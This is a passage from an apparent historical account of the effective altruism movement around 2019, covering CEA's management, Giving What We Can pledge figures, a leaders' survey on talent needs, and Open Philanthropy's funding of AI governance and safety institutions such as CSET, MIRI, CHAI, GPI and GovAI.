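Dalton's remedy was to do fewer things and do them better. Staff began to log the promises they had made to donors, grantees and members, and CEA promoted more experienced managers. It also cut back EA Grants, a programme for individuals and small projects, which made 11 grants worth $199,862 in 2019 and early 2020 and then stopped considering new ones. CEA ended the year with 18 full-time staff and two full-time contractors, having spent about $6.24m against a budget of $6.95m. Part of that gap came from the smaller grants programme, and part from an accounting change that moved advance payments for the next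 San Francisco conference into the following year. In *CEA's plans for 2020* (2020), Dalton proposed to concentrate on groups and community support, and to consider turning the fundraising projects into separate organisations.

### Ten years of the pledge

Giving What We Can belongs to the older side of the movement. Its original purpose was to relieve global poverty, and most people can keep its 10% pledge without changing jobs. On its tenth anniversary, 14 November, Giving What We Can (2019) reported that it had grown from 23 members to more than 4,000, who had given over $125m to effective charities. According to CEA, members reported donating $24m in the latest year, or about $6,000 per member.

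Recruitment had been slowing for three years, however. Giving What We Can's database gives these totals for new lifetime pledges, by the year in which each began:

| Year | New pledges |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 399 |
| 2015 | 687 |
| 2016 | 979 |
| 2017 | 920 |
| 2018 | 618 |
| 2019 | 533 |
| 2020 | 1,043 |
| 2021 | 1,231 |
| 2022 | 1,520 |
| 2023 | 584 |
| 2024 | 790 |

The fall in new members after 2016 probably had more to do with neglect of recruitment than with fading interest in giving. Giving What We Can had run a recruitment drive in each of the three holiday seasons from 2014, and all of CEA worked on the last one. In mid-January 2017, CEA stopped trying to increase membership. A former employee calculated in 2018 that Giving What We Can had gained 1,152 members since then, compared with 1,528 in the preceding period of equal length. That is a 25% drop, but membership had been growing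 faster each year, and the drop was about 50% relative to that trend.

Julia Wise already worked full-time on community health when she took over Giving What We Can in 2017. *Our Mistakes*, a page on its website, records that the form for taking the pledge was broken for two weeks that year. CEA spent part of 2019 planning to hire someone who could give the project proper attention, and Giving What We Can (2020) announced in July that Luke Freeman would lead it and make it more independent. Its *January 2021 Newsletter* (2021) counted 1,008 new members for 2020, slightly below the later database figure but almost twice the number for 2019. Freeman arrived halfway through the year, so his arrival can't explain the whole rise.

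Recruitment fell sharply again in 2023, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Recruitment has since recovered. Giving What We Can became a separate legal entity in 2024 and gained about 1,100 new pledgers in 2025, according to *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), which set a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026. The organisation's web page *A powerful community of effective givers* now lists 11,409 lifetime pledgers and $396m in donations through members' pledges, including temporary ones.

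Those totals include many people who no longer report any giving. Of 94 people in the database who pledged in 2011, 63% recorded a donation in their first year and 30% did so twelve years later. Some of the others may give without recording it. The average recorded across all 94 still rose from $4,500 to about $12,800 a year in 2024 dollars, because those who kept reporting gave much more.

### What leaders said they needed

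Each year CEA also ran the Leaders Forum, a retreat for people who influence the movement's direction. Around the start of July 2019, CEA and 80,000 Hours sent a questionnaire to 56 people connected with the event, and 33 replied. Six worked at Open Philanthropy, four at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and three each at CEA and 80,000 Hours. The Global Priorities Institute and the Effective Altruism Foundation supplied two each. There was one from each of seven others:

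- Animal Charity Evaluators
- the Center for Applied Rationality
- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- DeepMind
- Effective Giving
- the Good Food Institute
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Three more worked at organisations so small that naming them would identify the respondents, and the last three were large donors or advisers. Some respondents led their organisations and others were ordinary staff.

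Respondents could choose up to six kinds of talent that would be needed over the next five years. For the movement as a whole, they most often chose expertise in government and policy (12.9% of answers) and management (12.3%). For their own organisations, Rethink Charity reports, the most common choices were generalist researchers (9.4%), operations staff (8.9%) and managers (7.8%). Technical expertise in AI made up about 7% of answers in both cases.

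Operations, the work of running an organisation's finances, offices and hiring, had been the greatest need a year earlier. In *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 80,000 Hours counted 41 mentions of it across the two questions. In 2019 it came sixth, with 16 fewer mentions after adjusting for the number of replies. The shortage may have been easing. Respondents still saw more need for operations staff in their own organisations than in the movement generally, perhaps because they overestimated how well other organisations were doing.

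Other answers had changed little. In 2018 organisations had rated how far a lack of talent held them back at 2.8 out of 4, and a lack of money at 1.5. When the 2019 questionnaire asked what else limited them, respondents mentioned the capacity to manage and train new people far more than any other factor. One wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better. Another said that training people for new kinds of work was a much bigger obstacle than finding good candidates.

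Respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources over five years, counting both money and the time of its thousand or so most engaged members. On average, they allocated 54.3% to long-term causes such as AI and pandemic preparedness, 23.5% to global health and animal welfare, and 20.3% to building the movement and researching its priorities. Almost all respondents allocated something to each of the three.

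The answers were rough. Many respondents probably gave them quickly, and nobody had told them how resources were currently divided. One reader of the results pointed out that the average share for wild animal welfare, 3.5%, implied 35 of the thousand people, when the main group in that field employed eight, mostly part-time.

The respondents were also not confident that they had found the right causes. Their median estimate was a 36.5% chance that some neglected problem deserved more than a fifth of all resources, a larger share than they gave on average to any single cause on the list. Asked what the movement might regret in five years, two worried about putting too much into AI. One of them thought AI would probably turn out to be a "damp squib", which now looks wrong. Another respondent feared a catastrophic scandal over members' personal conduct, but the scandal that came in 2022 was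 a fraud at a donor's company.

### Whose views the survey captured

When CEA published the results on the EA Forum, a commenter objected that the respondents came mostly from organisations focused on longtermism, and especially on AI. The commenter estimated that about half were based in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. The list had nobody from GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, or from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new ones. The average share for AI was about 30%, which would be a poor measure of leaders' views if CEA had left out those most likely to disagree.

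Aaron Gertler, who wrote up the survey for CEA, accepted that the event leaned towards longtermism. He said CEA had chosen people who thought about the movement's overall direction, and that the head of a malaria charity would have gained little from most of the sessions. Three of the seven missing organisations the commenter had listed had been invited but did not reply.

Dalton was blunter, writing that CEA had a history of "pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways". His example was an *EA Handbook* he had published himself, which over-represented AI safety. He and two colleagues had voted on the guest list, so he thought it reflected their networks and assumptions. He thought the guests were better described as people whom CEA staff found it useful to bring together, and that "Leaders Forum" was probably the wrong name. He suggested that in future CEA might instead pay an independent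 contractor to find and survey people who had spent years comparing causes.

80,000 Hours had tested for this bias in 2018, when it asked leaders how much good a donation to each of CEA's funds would do. It repeated the question with people at global health and animal charities who had considered themselves effective altruists before taking those jobs. The medians below count a donation to the fund for building the movement as 100:

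| Fund | Leaders | Health and animal charity staff | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term future | 167 | 100 | 100 |
| Animal welfare | 10 | 133 | 23 |
| Global health and development | 5 | 33 | 10 |

Adding the second group, of at most 13 people, left the long-term fund well ahead but cut its lead over global health from about 33 times to 10. The choice of whom to invite therefore had a large effect on how strong the leaders' preference appeared.

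### What other members thought

The annual EA Survey reached far more people. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, global poverty was still the most popular single cause, followed by climate change and then AI risk. This ranking partly reflects the survey's list of options, which split the votes of people concerned with the long term among AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. When respondents had to pick one broad area, 40.8% chose the long-term future, more than chose any other.

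Members therefore differed from the leaders less than the popularity of global poverty suggests. Many had also moved in the leaders' direction. About 42% had changed their main cause since joining, and most of these had started with global poverty. The most engaged members were the most likely to favour long-term causes. The movement's arguments may have persuaded them, but people who already cared about the far future may also have been more likely to stay and get involved. Rethink Priorities warned against reading too much into the link between engagement and choice of cause, since its statistical models explained at most about 15% of the variation in people's choices.

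On careers, members complained of almost the opposite problem to leaders. Asked what kept them from getting more involved, 29% of respondents said there were too few jobs that suited them, and 23% said jobs at EA organisations were too hard to get. Of the survey's respondents, 207 worked at an EA organisation, and another 607 never had but had applied or planned to. Half of those who described their career plans named only one path, which left them few alternatives if they were rejected.

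### How a shortage of talent can leave applicants without jobs

In its early years, the movement encouraged many people to "earn to give" by taking well-paid jobs and donating much of the income. As large donors arrived, particularly Open Philanthropy, advisers began to say that the movement was short of talent rather than money. *The career and the community* (2019), a blog post from March, called this phrase very misleading. It had led capable people, especially recent graduates, to seek jobs at EA organisations, and many became disillusioned when they could not find one.

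By then 80,000 Hours had accepted part of the blame. It had published *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* in November 2018, and in April 2019 it added a note to its older survey report directing readers to the correction. 80,000 Hours explained that fields usually lack people with particular combinations of skills rather than talent in general. One example is machine learning researchers who also understand the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). The rarer the combination, the harder the post is to fill, and the less likely any given applicant is to qualify. A typical hiring round accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so even an organisation three times as keen to hire would turn down at least 70%.

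Raising salaries solves less of the problem than one might expect. Suppose an organisation with ten equally paid staff has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh. If it gives everyone the same rise out of fairness, the new hire costs 1.1 salaries plus ten rises of 0.1, or 2.1 times the old salary. Many people who want these jobs are also not mainly motivated by money.

The EA Survey partly supports this account. Of the 1,206 people who reported at least three years' work or graduate study in some field, 27% had a background in software engineering, which leaders had rarely asked for in 2018. Only 13, about 1%, had a background in technical AI safety. Management is harder to explain, because 214 respondents had experience of it. Much of that experience may have been in ordinary companies, while several leaders said they needed people who could supervise open-ended research and decide what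 was worth doing.

A shortage of managers can produce a surplus of applicants. If an organisation has money and plenty of good candidates but nobody with time to train them, it will turn most of them away, and one more manager might allow it to hire several. Open Philanthropy's experience fits this pattern. *A naive analysis on if EA is talent constrained* quotes it as saying that more than a hundred applicants for its research jobs had very strong CVs, but that the ability to put such people to work was weak. The post identifies only two kinds of longtermist job for which anyone had given specific evidence of a shortage: AI policy work in the United States and "disentanglement research", which means turning a confused new problem into questions that other people can study.

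Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, later came to a similar view, arguing that the movement's main bottlenecks were specialist skills and the capacity of its organisations, including managers who could train people, rather than talent in general or money.

### Dalton's resignation

CEA grew a good deal under Dalton. When he resigned in February 2023, he estimated that its events were producing five times as many new connections as in 2019, and that people were spending ten times as long on the EA Forum. In *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* (2023), he wrote that his mental health had been bad since FTX collapsed in November. He had loved building a team and a product, but his job had become dealing with journalists and lawyers at unpredictable hours, which he thought he was less good at. He had been trying for some time to have a leadership team run CEA, with himself as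 one member, and he expected that team to continue under an interim director.

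## Who paid for AI risk work, and what two Oxford institutes did with the money

Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of CEA's funding, was also the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna runs with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that Open Philanthropy had recommended more than $200m in grants that year. Most of this went to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends and to six programmes: AI risk, pandemic preparedness, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, scientific research and effective altruism.

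### How Open Philanthropy chose its grants

Open Philanthropy's public page for a grant usually named a grant investigator, the staff member who had examined the case for it. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the largest AI grant of 2019, and Daniel Dewey investigated a set of fellowships for doctoral students. Both followed an approach Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

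That approach works badly for grants that might do harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from the end of 2020, gives an example. Suppose a $1m grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each.

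Open Philanthropy often found it hard to tell whether a policy would help or harm in AI governance, the study and practice of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how AI is developed and used. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Open Philanthropy therefore paid mostly for research, training and advice, and supported advocacy only for the few goals it had come to think were beneficial.

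Open Philanthropy used a committee to set the size of its grants to several of its largest grantees within the EA movement. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, a page last updated in September 2019, describes the method. Staff and trusted outside advisers read material from the organisations, met to discuss it, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget, part of which they could save for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals, so one member could raise a grant that the others were less enthusiastic about. It was trying this because its staff had struggled to judge how large the grants should be and did not know the organisations well enough to hold them to account. It also warned that other donors seemed to think it had investigated these groups more deeply than it had.

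Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest donor, was spending much less than it could have. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky explained that it had decided to hold more money in reserve until it was surer of its priorities. He expected longtermist causes to receive large sums eventually, but thought they had fewer projects ready for funding. Open Philanthropy was therefore already doing some of the saving that MacAskill said almost nobody considered, though it planned to wait years rather than centuries. Its staff were also writing three reports on whether transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution, was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. The work was harder than they had expected, and all three reports were unfinished when Karnofsky reviewed the year.

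### A think tank in Washington

Georgetown University received by far the largest AI grant, $55m over five years, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. CSET would offer the US government nonpartisan technical analysis of new technologies and their effects on security, beginning with AI.

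Its director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and sat on a national commission on AI created by Congress. He had also spent years in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible per dollar. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

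Open Philanthropy set out its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought national security officials were too concerned with technological superiority, a criticism it took from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. A country that is ahead in AI can still suffer accidents. It can also suffer what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than from any one part, such as an arms race that no participant wanted. Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action to grow, and wanted officials to understand these dangers before they acted.

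Open Philanthropy acknowledged several risks in supporting CSET. People understood advanced AI so poorly that useful advice might not yet be possible. By drawing attention to the subject, CSET might prompt regulation too early, which Open Philanthropy thought could be harmful. Much also depended on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left.

He left for the White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy had added $8m that January, while he was still director, and in August it awarded another $38.9m over three years. Under his successor, Dewey Murdick, CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100m. It then had over 50 full-time staff, had published more than 120 reports, and had former employees at the National Security Council and in Congress. Those numbers measure activity and access, but they are weaker evidence that officials now worry more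 about accidents and arms races, which was the purpose of the grant.

### The technical grants

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, received $2,652,500 over two years for alignment research, workshops and internships. The committee set the figure in February, and Open Philanthropy added to it in November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains the amount only as the committee's combined judgement, so an outsider cannot tell what would have made it larger or smaller. The committee also set the size of MIRI's next grant, which was $7.7m.

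Dewey's programme chose eight doctoral students from more than 175 applicants to share about $2.3m over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes their broad mandate to decide which research would be most valuable. Several worked on making machine learning reliable or fair. Smitha Milli, at Berkeley, studied how a system could learn what people want when they behave irrationally. Aidan Gomez, at Oxford, worked on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. He co-founded the language model company Cohere the same year, so a fellowship meant to encourage caution about AI could also help someone who would speed up its development.

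Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, received $1.1m over three years to pay students. The students would work on topics including robustness (how well systems cope with unfamiliar conditions) and ways of combining different people's preferences, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), also at Berkeley, opened in 2016 with $5.6m from Open Philanthropy. In 2019 it received only $200,000 directly. Another $955,000 went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups, for its work with CHAI. This included $250,000 to hire engineers, because professors and students had persuaded Open Philanthropy that engineers could help CHAI make more progress.

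### What the year's total means

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* and the pages for individual grants list at least eight awards dated 2019 under the AI programme. The last column shows each award divided by its term.

| Grant | Month | Amount | Years | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January | $55,000,000 | 5 | $11,000,000 |
| BERI, engineers for CHAI | January | $250,000 | Not stated | $250,000 |
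| MIRI | February | $2,652,500 | 2 | $1,326,250 |
| Doctoral fellowships | May | $2,325,000 | 5 | $465,000 |
| Ought, research on breaking hard questions into small parts | November | $1,000,000 | 2 | $500,000 |
| BERI, collaboration with CHAI | November | $705,000 | 2 | $352,500 |
| CHAI | November | $200,000 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Steinhardt | December | $1,111,000 | 3 | $370,333 |
| Total | | $63,243,500 | | $14,364,083 |

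CSET accounts for 87% of the total, or 77% when each award is spread over its term. Open Philanthropy had made one very large grant for policy advice in Washington and several small ones for technical research, mostly in Berkeley. The yearly figures show the money committed in 2019 rather than the money grantees had available that year. MIRI, for instance, was still drawing on a three-year grant from 2017.

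AI's share of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2019 depends on which year the CSET grant is assigned to. The database dates it to January 2019, but Karnofsky had already counted it in his review of 2018. AI made up at most a third of the $200m or more that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2019 if the grant is included, and about 4% if it is not. In its account of the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy said it still gave less each year to AI than to global health or scientific research.

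Open Philanthropy also filed some relevant grants outside the programme, including $4.8m for 80,000 Hours, whose advice covered careers in AI safety, and $100,000 for an AI forecasting tournament. Neither Oxford institute described below appears in the table. Open Philanthropy made a grant to GPI in 2018 and supported GovAI through awards in 2018 and 2020.

A single year is a poor guide to Open Philanthropy's AI funding. Its own list includes only two grants in 2019 that were at least partly about AI governance, and 17 in 2020. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 awards, found that the annual total rose by about $9m a year from 2015 to 2021, but with only seven yearly totals the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The amounts also don't show what the grants achieved. Open Philanthropy had begun to evaluate its own impact, but so far it saw hints of success only in criminal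 justice and farm animal welfare, where results come sooner.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in early 2018 to interest academics in how to do the most good with given resources. In the 2018–19 academic year it hired two postdoctoral researchers and made longtermism its main subject, and every researcher worked on at least one project about it. GPI revised its research agenda in February 2019. By the end of the year it had published 13 working papers, including the case for strong longtermism and the objections of Tarsney and Mogensen.

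Some of the other papers also raised problems for longtermists. One considers whether people may give less weight to later generations for the same kind of reason that lets parents favour their own children. It defends this "discounting for kinship" against Parfit's objections and finds it most plausible for decisions that concern the whole world. This would give a principled basis for the discount that MacAskill had wanted his definition to exclude. Another paper treats the moral theories a person is torn between as parties to a negotiation. This makes it harder for a theory the person barely believes to dictate the outcome merely because it implies that the stakes are enormous.

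GPI meant to combine philosophy with economics, but everyone on its research team with a doctorate was a philosopher. This gap mattered because economists have studied discounting, growth and the timing of spending for decades. GPI tried to fill it with visitors and events, including a workshop on the economics of catastrophe and a summer programme that brought 14 young researchers to Oxford for up to eight weeks. Since its founding it had received £2.5m from Open Philanthropy and £3m from private donors.

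### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), directed by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom had founded at Oxford. GovAI had five full-time researchers in 2018, according to Anderljung's *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report*, and a core team of seven a year later. It accepted five of the more than 250 people who applied for its first fellowship. Jobs at EA organisations also attracted far more people than there were places.

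Dafoe and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,000 Americans for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They found that 82% thought AI or robots should be carefully managed, but that trust in the governments and companies that might manage them was low to moderate. The statement was too general to show much about which rules people would accept, and Zhang found no consensus when she looked at particular uses such as facial recognition. Nearly as many respondents opposed (27%) as supported (31%) building machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, a forecast that looks less naive in 2026 than it did in 2019. Reading a message about AI's threat to humanity did not change people's policy preferences.

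A second project dealt with what should happen if AI made one company extraordinarily rich. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits too large to earn without an economically transformative breakthrough. The money would benefit humanity broadly, especially people harmed by the technology. A company would have much less to lose by promising early, while it doubts it will ever earn such profits, than after it has earned them. The promise could be hard to enforce, since a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to refuse. O'Keefe wrote a separate report on legal tools for keeping agreements in force through that kind of upheaval.

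GovAI's most lasting idea may be structural risk. Analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse, when someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, and accidents, when a system behaves as nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. A technology can also change people's circumstances so that even careful, well-meaning people make dangerous decisions. Before the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, yet on one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, they helped turn a crisis into a war. AI could have a similar effect if it helped countries track each other's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its nuclear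 weapons might use them first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Competition can also make the technology itself less safe. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 after engineers had switched off its emergency braking. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators blamed its vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that technical skill is not enough, and that competitors need rules that bind all of them, which are much harder to create between countries than within one. Almost any disaster has structural causes, so the idea does not by itself show where to intervene, but it explains why AI governance needed political scientists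 and historians as well as engineers.

### Depending on one funder

When one organisation pays for much of a field, few people are in a position to correct its mistakes. By its own account, Open Philanthropy knew some grantees less well than it wanted to, and other donors took its grants as a sign of thorough vetting. Donors who follow its lead add money to the field but no independent judgment. Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, did this when he agreed in November 2019 to give about $5m a year at first for Open Philanthropy to allocate. Open Philanthropy's committee brought in only a little outside judgment, since its members were, in Open Philanthropy's words, "a small set of close-in people". Staff also moved between the funder and its grantees or worked with more than one grantee. Toner was affiliated with GovAI between her jobs at Open Philanthropy and CSET,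 and Zwetsloot worked with both GovAI and CSET.

However, much of this work might not have happened without Open Philanthropy. It noted that few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI, and thought this understandable because the subject was speculative and lay beyond most institutions' planning horizons. Other funding in 2019 mostly supports this account. The Hewlett Foundation gave Georgetown University's CSET $2m over two years for work on AI and cybersecurity, or $1m a year compared with Open Philanthropy's $11m. GovAI had support from the Future of Life Institute and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, but thanked Open Philanthropy especially. GPI was the exception, receiving more from private donors than from Open Philanthropy.

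The grantees also kept some independence from their funder's views. GPI used its money partly to publish some of the best objections to strong longtermism. Murdick argued that CSET's funding let its researchers choose the most important subjects, whereas researchers at many think tanks are tied to short-term projects. These points justify Open Philanthropy's decision to make the grants, but they do less to answer the worry about its judgement. If it was wrong about which risks mattered most, nobody else had enough money to fund the alternatives on a similar scale.

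Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. GovAI had left FHI in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, so it survived the closure. GPI received a further $3.3m from Open Philanthropy, partly to hire more philosophers and economists, but it closed in 2025.

Open Philanthropy's spending on AI has grown a great deal since 2019, when its seven technical grants came to $8.2m. In February 2025, some months before it became Coefficient Giving, it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and planned to award about $40m within five months.
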